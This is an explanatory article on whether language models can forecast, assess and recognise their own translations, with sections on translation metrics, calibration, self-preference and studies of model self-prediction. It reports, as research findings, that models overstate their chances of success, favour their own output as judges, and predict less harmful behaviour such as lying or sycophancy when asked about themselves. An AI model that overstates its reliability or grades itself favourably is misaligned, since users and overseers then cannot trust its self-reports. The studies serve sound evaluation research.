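# Can large language models judge their own translations and recognise their own text?

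## What self-assessment and self-recognition mean, and how translation quality is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text. Models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now translate between dozens of languages and also grade translations. Professional translators are slow and expensive, so a developer who wants to compare twenty systems in sixteen languages can rarely pay them to read everything. A language model often does the scoring instead, and sometimes it scores its own translations.

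That practice assumes that a model can detect something about the quality of its own output and grades that output as it would grade text from any other source.

### Forecasting, assessing and recognising

Self-assessment is a model's estimate of how good its own output is, made before or after producing it. A forecast is made before translating, so it can use only the source text, the languages involved and what the model learned in training about which tasks are hard. An assessment is made afterwards and can also compare the source with the finished translation. Researchers who predict translation quality from outside the model make the same distinction. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) separates difficulty prediction, which uses only the source, from quality estimation, which scores a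 finished translation without a correct version to compare it with.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish its own text from text by others without being told who wrote each. It concerns who wrote the text, not how good the text is.

A model can have any one of these abilities without the others. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I've entered the burrata dimension". The German translation used *eingeben*, which means to put something in, where the sentence needed a verb for going in. The English looks easy to translate, so a model would probably predict a good translation, and the mistake can be seen only in the German. A model might also correctly predict that it will do badly on a poem in Maasai, because there is little Maasai text to learn from, and then fail to find a single wrong word in its own draft, because the gap in vocabulary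 that caused the error also hides it. Recognition can rest on habits unrelated to accuracy, such as frequent use of certain connectives, and a model can find mistakes in a text without knowing who wrote it.

### What the model has in front of it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far, its context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the context and runs the step again. Suppose the model is translating the Italian *Non parliamo italiano* and has produced "We". It might give "don't" a probability of 0.7 and "do" 0.25, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. If the software picks "do", then "not" becomes nearly certain as the next token.

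Those probabilities give one kind of confidence, internal uncertainty, which researchers can read directly if they have access to the numbers. The other kind, verbalized confidence, is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, such as "90%". The model generates that figure token by token, like any other text. The two kinds can disagree, and neither necessarily tracks correctness. In translation, for example, a token may have a low probability only because the probability is split between two acceptable wordings, such as "don't" and "do not".

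The information a model can use to judge a text depends on where the question is asked. In the same conversation, the context still holds the source, the instructions, the translation and any written reasoning that the software has kept. The model can also use the intermediate numbers it computed for those earlier tokens. Markers in the context separate the model's turns from the user's, so the model can answer a question like "did you write the passage above?" by reading the markers, without having to recognise its own writing.

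A fresh session has no record of the earlier one, unless a product adds a memory feature, which a careful test switches off. The model receives only the text that the tester pastes in. Its parameters, the billions of numbers that training fixed, are unchanged, so it will tend to give a high probability to text it wrote earlier. This is a possible clue, but a weak one, because the model also gives a high probability to plain, ordinary prose by anyone, and models trained on similar data write in similar ways. Experiments are needed to show whether a model can use this clue to recognise its own text.

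A recognition test therefore needs a fresh session. An assessment can use either a fresh session or the original conversation, but the two tests differ slightly because in the original conversation the model grades work labelled as its own.

### Why scoring a translation is hard

A sentence has many correct translations, and as Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) point out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, nobody usually has all of them. The oldest automatic metrics therefore compare a translation with a single reference, a correct version normally written by a human translator. BLEU counts the short word sequences that the two share, and chrF does the same with character sequences.

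Word matching can score a wrong translation above a fair one. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Czech sentence whose British reference translation is "It was like having felt a draught from a grave." The translation being tested differs only in having "draft" for "draught". Two other candidates, invented for comparison, show the problem. "I felt as though a breath of air from the tomb had touched me" is a fair translation but shares very few word sequences with the reference. "It was like having felt a draught from a cave" is wrong but shares nearly all of them, so word matching scores it far higher.

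Self-assessment can have the same problem. A model that compares a translation with the wording it would have chosen is using that wording as a reference, and will judge good translations too harshly when they are worded differently.

### Human ratings

The simplest human method is direct assessment, in which a rater reads the translation and scores it from 0 to 100. It is quick and needs little training, but the score does not show what went wrong, and two raters can score the same translation differently, for example 70 and 85.

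Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, replaces the impression with a weighted count. Professional translators mark every error, assign it to a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and grade it as major or minor. In the scheme of Freitag and colleagues, a major error costs 5 points and a minor one 1 point. A minor slip of punctuation costs 0.1, because it is easy to fix and leaves the meaning alone. A comma that changes the meaning, like the one missing from "Let's eat grandma", costs the full 5. A passage too garbled for anyone to pick out single errors costs 25. So a segment with one major error, two minor ones and a stray comma gets

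5 + (2 × 1) + 0.1 = 7.1

and lower is better, although many papers put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. The weights are a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 as the best balance between stable rankings and the power to tell systems apart, which is sensible but does not prove that one reversed meaning equals five awkward phrases. The count also grows with length. Kocmi and colleagues give the case of a passage with two major errors, which scores −10; write the same passage out twice and it scores −20, though the translation is no worse.

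Their own method, error span annotation, keeps the error marking but doesn't calculate the score from it. The annotator highlights each error as minor or major, without categorising it, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the highlights still visible. The burrata sentence got 70. Its annotator had marked two places, because the wrong verb also led to the wrong auxiliary. A score based on an error count would penalise that mistake twice, whereas a person giving an overall score can treat it as one.

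In 2026 the field's main yearly competition, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), moved to a contrastive version of ESA. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, so that an error they spot in one helps them find it in the next. WMT26 (2026) shows its annotators three translations at a time. Scores go up in steps of five. A score of 85 or more means that the meaning is complete, the language is natural and the text needs little or no proofreading. A text scoring 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, one scoring 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision, and one scoring 20 or below has to be translated again.

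These bands matter because checking a model's confidence requires a threshold for success. WMT26 calls a segment error-free if it needs no corrections to read fluently and agree with the source, and has no faults of style or register. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) turns a similar standard into a rule for older data, requiring a score of at least 85 and no marked error. If the minimum score is lowered to 65, more translations pass, so a model that looked overconfident under the first rule may look about right under the second even though its estimates haven't changed.

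Human scores are the standard for everything else in this field, but they are not fully reliable. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, note that the task is subjective and that annotators differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency. For this reason, studies often average scores from two or more people for each translation.

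### Trained metrics and LLM judges

A trained metric is a neural network that learns to predict the score a human would give. COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computes a score from the three (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). It learned from direct assessments that raters had made for earlier competitions. COMETKiwi works similarly but without the reference, which makes it a quality estimation system.

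MetricX-25 is built from Google's language model Gemma 3. Juraska and colleagues replaced the part that writes text with a part that outputs one number, and trained the result first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of those and MQM scores. A line in the input specifies which kind of score to predict. In the second stage, some training examples include a reference and others don't, so the same network can score translations with or without one. They also added artificial bad translations, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because real competition data contains too few of these for the network to learn from. Such a metric learns to imitate raters, and it can pick up their habits as well as their judgement.

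An LLM judge needs no such training because it is a general language model prompted to assess a translation. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT models the source and the translation and asked for a score from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). One version of the prompt also included a human reference translation. Later judges also identify and correct errors. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) use a single prompt to request the wrong phrases, a correction for each and a full corrected version. Lavie and colleagues explain the task with the example *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian"), translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A judge of this type should mark "I" and "Spanish", give a score of about 25 out of 100, and supply the correct translation.

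Quality estimation means judging a translation without a reference translation. In self-assessment, a model does this for its own translation. It has no outside help, so a model that took *italiano* to mean "Spanish" when translating may well repeat the mistake when checking.

Judges also have two easily confused tasks, ranking whole systems by their average score and scoring a single segment correctly. A judge that gives 95 to most of what it reads will often score two translations of the same sentence equally. Over a thousand sentences, though, the better system receives more 95s and ends with the higher average. Such a judge could help a company choose between two translation products and still be of no use to a model choosing between two of its own drafts.

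### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual rate of success. Suppose a model translates ten sentences and states 90% confidence in each, but human readers find only six acceptable. The model is poorly calibrated here, because nine should have been acceptable at that level of confidence.

The usual summary number is expected calibration error. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of successes, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to how many answers it holds:

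ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

With all ten answers in one bin the sum is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, whatever the overall level of confidence. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) explains for translation scores. The curve plots the share of acceptable translations that pass against the share of unacceptable ones that pass, for every possible pass mark. The area under it is 1 for a perfect sorter and 0.5 for guesswork. For small examples, it is easier to pair every acceptable translation with every unacceptable one, which here gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the acceptable translation has the higher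 confidence, with a tie counting as half.

Three invented models, each with six acceptable translations out of ten, show how far the two properties can come apart:

| Model | Confidence in the six acceptable | Confidence in the four unacceptable | Average confidence | ECE (bins ten points wide) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| B | 96% | 81% | 90% | 0.35 | 1.0 |
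| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.5 |

Model B is as overconfident on average as model A, and its expected calibration error is slightly worse, but it ranks every good translation above every bad one. An editor who accepts everything it scores above 90% gets all six good translations and none of the bad ones. Model C is perfectly calibrated but would not help the editor tell good translations from bad ones. If model B had given 99% confidence to one of its four failures, that failure would outrank all six successes, 18 of the 24 pairs would be ranked correctly, and the AUC would fall to 0.75.

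In practice, discrimination is harder to do without. Someone with a record of past results can correct model B's inflated figures by mapping them onto lower ones, but no mapping helps with model A, which gives every translation the same number. A high AUC does not determine where to set the pass mark, however. Model B passes every translation at a mark of 80% and none at 97%. Garland and Berger therefore look for scorers whose results change little when the pass mark moves slightly, since the best mark on old data may not be the best on new data.

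### What chance looks like in a recognition test

A model that has to pick its own text out of two will be right 50% of the time by guessing. With ten candidates, guessing gives 10%. A score of 40% is therefore worse than guessing when there are two texts, but much better than guessing when there are ten. The number of trials also matters. Over 100 pairs, guessing will usually give between 40 and 60 correct answers, so a score of 56 is not evidence that the model recognises its own text. A score well below chance, such as 20 out of 100, shows that the model can tell the two texts apart but is labelling them the wrong way round.

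Accuracy can be misleading in yes-or-no tests when most of the texts are not the model's own. Suppose a model sees 100 texts one at a time, ten of which it wrote, and is asked each time whether it is the author. A model that always answers "no" is right 90 times without recognising anything. A model that claims eight of its own ten texts, but also wrongly claims 18 of the other 90, is right only 80 times (8 + 72), although it plainly recognises something. Calculating the success rate separately for the model's own texts and for the others, then averaging the two, corrects for this. The first model then scores 50% and the second 80%.

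Differences in quality can also distort the results of these tests. If a model's translation is usually the better one in each pair, the model will score above 50% by always picking the better text, without recognising its own.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own output higher than other judges' ratings or an independent standard would justify. A model can therefore rank its own translation first without bias, if that translation really is the best. Ranking it third would show strong bias if every other judge ranked it ninth.

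Self-preference does not require self-recognition. A model may give high marks to a phrasing because its own parameters make that phrasing the most probable. It will then favour its own work, and any work that resembles it, without identifying who wrote either. A model can also recognise its own text and still grade it fairly.

A self-bias score measures how much a model favours itself. It is the difference between the rank a model gives itself and the average rank that other models give it, so zero means agreement. Studies subtract in different orders, so a positive score means that a model overrates itself in one paper and underrates itself in another. The score also depends on the other judges' accuracy. If they all underrate some style, a model that writes in that style and rates it fairly will appear to favour itself.

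## Predicting success before starting a task

The most detailed study of whether language models can predict their own results used programming tasks, not translations. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their probability of success and compared it with their actual results. Code is well suited to this because automatic tests settle whether a program works, so nobody has to rate the result or choose a pass mark.

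### Forecasts on short programming problems

The first experiment used 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection. The researchers showed a model each problem, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was, from 0% to 100%, to get the solution right in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, the same model wrote the program and the researchers ran the tests. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that some models write before answering, because a model could otherwise use it to solve the problem before giving its estimate.

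All the models, from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, were overconfident. The average probability of success they stated was higher than the share of problems they solved. Among the Claude models, this gap shrank steadily as general ability rose, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Most models' forecasts separated the problems they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance. Most Claude models did this less well than several GPT and Llama models, although here too the stronger Claude models beat the weaker ones. The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late 2025, and the flat trend in two of the three families may not hold for their successors.

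### What experience of failure changes

In the second experiment, the model received nine contracts one after another, each to solve a BigCodeBench problem. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. Earlier contracts, programs and outcomes stayed in the context, and the model had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

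Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable problems, so half of all contracts were solvable. Accepting every contract earned nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would have made 50 cents per contract. Because the models had all solved and failed the same problems, a model could do well by detecting what is hard for language models in general, without knowing its own particular weaknesses.

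GPT 4.1 went on accepting almost as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half by the fifth contract, which is the ideal rate, and its profit rose even though its discrimination didn't improve. A model can increase its profit by raising its cut-off for accepting contracts, without ranking them any better. Suppose five of ten contracts are solvable. A model that accepts all ten makes $5 and loses $5. If it accepts only the five it rates most likely to succeed, and four of those are solvable, it makes a profit of $3.

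The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also made much more money with experience, mostly for this reason. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50% even after it had failed half the time.

A fixed threshold on the stated probability of success predicted nearly every decision the models made about whether to accept. The models were therefore acting consistently with their estimates, and their poor decisions came from those estimates being too high.

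### Forecasts during a long task

Barkan and colleagues expected a model's forecasts to improve once it had started work. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, where a model has to fix a reported fault in an existing software project. The model could run up to 70 commands, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, had significantly better discrimination after the work than after the first command. The Sonnet models' estimates at first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved discrimination. Their estimates then also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, until discrimination was worse than at the start. For several Sonnet models,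 discrimination recovered significantly when the researchers asked for a final estimate of the submitted work.

Models that used hidden reasoning in this experiment did no better than models without it. Two earlier studies that Barkan and colleagues cite, on trivia and multiple-choice questions, also found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before. A model has more information once it has finished a draft, but its estimate of the draft doesn't reliably become more accurate.

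### Other ways of asking

In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models predict a grade rather than a percentage. Before answering each question, a model predicted whether an LLM judge would grade its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions came from five collections covering medicine, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university examinations. Small models typically predicted their grade no better than a random guess, and sometimes worse. Larger models did better, especially those trained to reason first. This need not conflict with the findings of Barkan and colleagues, who switched off reasoning in their first experiment. A model that reasons before predicting can work out part of the answer on the way.

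Ashley and colleagues then gave each model a "report card" listing the grade it had received most often on each collection. The prediction accuracy of small models rose sharply on most collections, with average improvements of up to 55%. Training them to predict the grade worked about as well. But a model with a report card may simply be identifying a question as competition mathematics, for example, and repeating the grade listed for mathematics, which will be right as often as that grade occurs. That would help determine which kinds of question a phone should pass to a larger model, but not which individual mathematics problems the small model can solve.

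The wording of the question also matters. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort a task had needed and their ability to do it. The 38 tasks included one on translating proverbs. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 to 10.1 percentage points of AUC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this gain somewhat. Most of the ratings came after the answer, though Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that effort and ability were also more informative than confidence beforehand. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on recall tasks. Translation needs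 both reasoning and recall, so it isn't obvious which rating would suit it.

### Anticipating one's own answer

A model could predict its own success well if it could work out what it was going to write and then judge it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, tested these two abilities separately, without asking models to describe themselves.

The first test, the Delegate Game, lets the model either answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model with a usable signal of its own confidence should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest. Eight of eleven models raised their accuracy this way on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual ones. Much of that gap came from models that passed on too many questions or too few. The correlation between a model's choice to answer a question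 and whether it had earlier answered that question correctly is less affected by this problem. It was above zero for most models but reached only 0.32 at best, and part of that came from surface cues such as question length.

The second test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a multiple-choice question that it answered in an earlier session, but not the answer it gave. The prompt says, truthfully or not, that the earlier answer was wrong and that the model must choose a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have answered. Changes in a prompt's wording can also shift answers by accident, so a control prompt says only that the earlier answer was lost. If a model changes 10% of its answers in the control and 40% in the game, the increase is 30 of a possible 90 percentage points, which gives a score of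 one third.

Several recent models changed their answers significantly more often in the game, but this doesn't prove that they had anticipated their first answers. A model could get the same result by choosing at random, though almost all of them got more questions right on the second try than random choice would produce. Token probabilities are available for four of the models. When these four switched answers, they chose the option they had ranked second the first time in 43.5% to 73.1% of cases. Two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, also spread their probability more widely in the game than before, which fits a cruder strategy of adding noise. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* concludes that success was limited and that all but one of the models may have used a substitute for anticipation.

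To predict how well it will translate a sentence, a model needs only to detect that the sentence contains something it tends to get wrong. It doesn't need to anticipate the exact wording of its translation. That must be far harder than anticipating its answer to a multiple-choice question, which has only a few possible answers, because a paragraph can be translated in practically endless ways.

### Whether a forecast is about the model that makes it

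A model may predict its own success better than chance without having any self-knowledge. If it was trained on a lot of text about AI systems, it can predict that a language model will do badly at abstract algebra, and be right about itself because it is a language model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed an experiment to separate self-knowledge from this general knowledge about language models.

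The researchers measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of capability, lying under pressure and sycophancy (here, dropping a correct answer when the user objects). Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy test, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model drops a correct answer in that subject. They asked each model to predict its rate in each condition, then computed the correlation between predicted and actual rates.

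They then compared these predictions with an outside view, which predicts a model's rate from the average measured rate of the other models in the same condition. If the others give way in 40% of law questions and 10% of physics questions on average, the outside view predicts 40% and 10% for the remaining model too. Other comparisons asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you".

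| Basis of the prediction | Correlation, all nine evaluations | Correlation, capability only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's report on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Model's prediction about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of what other models predict about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
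| Outside view: other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The outside view has an unfair advantage because it uses real measurements, and Blandfort and Pawar do not treat it as a standard that self-prediction has to beat. Averaging several models' predictions also cancels some of their random errors, which probably explains part of the 0.35. It is fairer to compare asking about "you" with asking about AI agents in general, and asking about "you" did not detectably improve the predictions. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Three stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement.

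After subtracting what the outside view already explained, predictions made with the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This remaining correlation could reflect self-knowledge, or it could reflect a skill at reading the questions that the average of the other models does not capture.

How much a model could know about itself in particular depends on how much models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this as

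self-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

where r is the correlation between the outside view and the model's behaviour, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. For capability the share was only about 0.04, because models largely find the same exam subjects hard. On tests of whether an AI agent follows a company's policies it reached about 0.97. So the failure of self-reports on capability is weak evidence against self-knowledge, since there was hardly anything individual to know.

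Putting "you" in the question lowered the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by 0.15 on average and raised the predicted capability score. Such a bias would add to the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured.

Blandfort and Pawar tried to improve four models' predictions about themselves by training each model on a record of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour they had been trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they had been before.

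In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested knowledge of grammar, which is closer to what a translator needs. They used 21 open models, whose token probabilities anyone can read. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they recorded which sentence each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as a copy trained from a different random start. The answers were mostly correct, but they matched a near-twin's probabilities about as well as the model's own.

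### Predicting translation quality from the source

Translation researchers have long tried to predict quality before anyone translates, usually with a separate tool. The "hindsight" experiments of Marmonier and colleagues used a real project in which two people translated English Wikipedia segments into French. For each segment, they had nine machine translations to choose from, and they corrected the result into a final version, which serves as the reference. The experiments excluded 165 segments that one model, DeepSeek-R1, had refused to translate, leaving 6,028.

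Marmonier and colleagues compared twelve measures of difficulty with two automatic scores of the translations, COMET and translation edit rate (TER). TER is the number of edits needed to turn the machine's version into the final one, divided by the length of the final version. They reported Kendall's τ, which is the share of segment pairs that the measure and the score rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.15 means that they agree on about 57 or 58 pairs in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

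The results depended heavily on which score was used. Two neural networks called Sentinel, which are trained to predict a translation's score from the source alone, reached a τ of 0.30 to 0.46 with COMET, and longer segments had clearly lower COMET scores (−0.26 to −0.33). With TER, the Sentinel correlations shrank to between −0.05 and −0.16 (the sign flips because a low TER is good), and length hardly mattered. Marmonier and colleagues suspect that the COMET figures overstate how well the predictors work. Sentinel and COMET are built on the same language model and probably share training data, and COMET may have learned to give long sentences lower scores just because they are long.

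The steadiest predictor of TER was the surprisal of a small translation model, meaning how improbable its own translation of the segment was under that model. Its correlation with TER was 0.14 to 0.16 for most systems, including much larger ones, so one system's uncertainty helped predict another's errors. Using the actual translation helped less than one might expect. MetricX, which scored the translations without a reference, had an average correlation with TER of 0.20 for conventional translation systems and 0.15 for language models.

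These are automatic scores for one language pair and one kind of text. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, used human scores for eleven language directions from the 2024 WMT competition, and also tested language models as predictors. They computed τ for each system and language and averaged the results. The best source-only tool, a retrained Sentinel, reached 0.182, and counting the tokens in the source reached 0.121. Both language models did worse than the token count. GPT-4o scored 0.077, or 0.080 when the prompt named the target language, and Cohere's Command A scored 0.072, or 0.104 with the target language named.

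Length does not predict some kinds of difficulty well. A later Sentinel model rated "City get a nice easy draw at home" as difficult, presumably because a translator has to know that City is a football club and what a draw is. In specialised writing, vocabulary can matter most. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports expert ratings of translations from Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. Language models averaged 95.2 out of 100 on an expository text and 79.9 on a work about drugs. Two passages full of technical terms accounted for most of the drop, and the others scored within four points of the expository text.

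### A hard text and a text that one model will get wrong

Proietti and colleagues define the difficulty of a text x as d(m, l, x), the human score for system m's translation of x into language l. A lower score means the text is harder for that system. To predict its own success, a model has to estimate this score with itself as m. But the study asked GPT-4o and Command A what level of proficiency a translator would need. Their poor results show that they judge difficulty poorly, not whether a model can predict its own failures.

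The two questions could differ greatly. Proietti and colleagues calculated how well a predictor would do if it were given each text's average human score across all systems and languages. Its predictions would correlate only weakly with the scores of individual systems, with a τ of 0.224, or 0.301 if it were given the average for each language separately. Doing better would require information about the particular system or the person who rated it. The difficulty of texts for one translation system also correlated only weakly with their difficulty for another, with a τ between 0.151 and 0.221. The correlation was highest between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

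This seems to contradict Blandfort and Pawar's result on capability, where models shared nearly all their difficulties, but the two studies rank different things. Blandfort and Pawar used scores for exam subjects, which average many questions, and corrected for noise. A translation score is one person's rating of one passage, and in 2024 the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100. When most scores are this close, a rater's mood can reverse the order of two texts. Some of the disagreement between translation systems must be real, because they have different training data and different gaps in vocabulary. Nobody has measured how much is real, and that amount limits how much self-knowledge could improve a translation forecast.

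### How far the evidence carries over to translation

No published study appears to have asked models to forecast the score of their own translations and then pick those translations out of an anonymous set. Related work covers parts of the question. In the Last Translation Benchmark, models write their own checks before translating. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that ten models were close to chance at naming which of them had written a text.

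Overconfidence is the finding most likely to carry over to translation. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, and the bias in favour of "you" also suggests overconfidence. The degree of overconfidence won't carry over, because the success rate in translation depends on the pass mark. A model that always predicts a 90% chance of success would look well calibrated on easy news text between English and Spanish, but badly overconfident on Galen's writing about drugs.

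Discrimination is harder to transfer. Across languages and types of text, a model could probably make useful forecasts just from knowing which languages have little written text, though a table of past scores by language pair should be more reliable. Predicting which of two ordinary sentences in the same language pair will be translated better requires much finer distinctions. Even Sentinel, a tool built for this purpose, does only a little better than guessing.

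A translation experiment could use the same controls as Blandfort and Pawar. Each model would forecast its own score on a passage and the score of a capable model in general. Researchers would then compare both forecasts with the average score that human raters gave the other systems on that passage. If a model's forecast for itself still predicted its failures after that comparison, it would have shown some knowledge of its own translation ability.

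## Marking doubtful words in one's own translation

After translating a text, a model can mark the words it doubts. An editor could then check those words first, provided they are often wrong. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense tested this in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) on two open models, Cohere's Aya23 and Meta's Llama3-70B.

Both models had translated English texts into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian for the 2024 WMT competition, and human annotators had marked the errors using error span annotation. Marashian and colleagues had 634 annotated translations for each model and language pair, and used 100 for tuning and the other 534 for testing. They counted every token inside a marked span as wrong, whether the error was minor or major.

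### Asking the model and reading its probabilities

The researchers collected verbalized confidence in five ways. In the simplest, the model lists every stretch of the translation that it isn't confident about. In the other four, it judges either one word or one token at a time, with a separate prompt for each. It answers with either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which the researchers converted to numbers in steps of 0.2. For Czech, scoring every word with a number took about 6,800 prompt tokens per translation, compared with about 130 for the list.

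Marashian and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in a separate session from the translation, and their prompt attributed the text only to "an LLM", so that the model would not favour work labelled as its own. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can find mistakes in its own translation without being told who produced it.

They compared these answers with two internal measures. The first is the probability the model gave each token when it wrote it. The second is entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the tokens it could have written:

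entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Low entropy means high certainty. Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens share it equally and 2 bits when four do.

The researchers used the 100 tuning translations to choose a cut-off between right and wrong scores for each method and model. The list needed no cut-off, because a token is either on it or not.

### Why a good word can have a low probability

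A sentence often has several good continuations that share the available probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with "computer" and "PC". Even when a model gives almost all the probability to words for one object, each word may receive only part of it.

Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, give an example from Whisper, a speech model, translating spoken Vietnamese into English. Whisper correctly produced "elephants" with high probability, but mistranslated the Vietnamese word for "giraffes" as "raccoons", with low probability. At a third point, it split most of its probability between a comma, "like" and "such as", any of which would have been acceptable.

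Suppose a model has translated a sentence as far as "The park has many animals". For the next token, it gives a probability of 0.35 to a comma, 0.30 to "like" and 0.25 to "such", and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over ten tokens (these numbers are invented). It writes the comma. Later in the sentence it writes "raccoons", also with a probability of 0.35, but the other 0.65 is spread evenly over 65 tokens. Both tokens have the same probability, although the comma was a safe choice between good wordings and "raccoons" was a guess.

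Entropy is about 2.2 bits for the comma and 4.8 bits for "raccoons", so it distinguishes these two cases. But it can also mislead. If a model gives "giraffes" and "raccoons" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is only 1 bit, so the model looks more certain than it did when choosing between a comma and "like".

To correct this, Dinh and Niehues sort the tokens by probability, find the last steep drop, and give every token above it the group's combined probability. The comma would then score 0.90 instead of 0.35. Over fourteen tests of translation, summarisation and question answering, the average correlation with quality was 0.293 for this method, 0.222 for entropy and 0.085 for plain probability. Most of the quality scores came from automatic metrics.

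The correction fails when all the leading candidates are wrong. The smallest Whisper model translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it". After "There we", its leading candidates were "are", "have" and "go", which are all fluent but have nothing to do with the source. Adding their probabilities together makes the wrong translation look more reliable. Training can tie a system's probabilities more closely to translation quality, but otherwise a high probability may mean only that a word fits the words before it.

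Verbalized confidence could in principle avoid this problem, because a model asked whether "like" is correct doesn't have to split probability between "like" and "such as".

### How many errors the methods found

Marashian and colleagues scored error detection with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × errors found ÷ (tokens flagged + tokens actually wrong)

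Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 60 of them wrong. A method that flags 200 tokens and catches 22 of the errors has an F1 of 44 ÷ 260, or about 0.17. It has missed 38 errors and raised 178 false alarms. This was the level of the best result in the study, averaged over the five languages:

| Method | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B | Calibration error, Aya23 | Calibration error, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
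| Random labels | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
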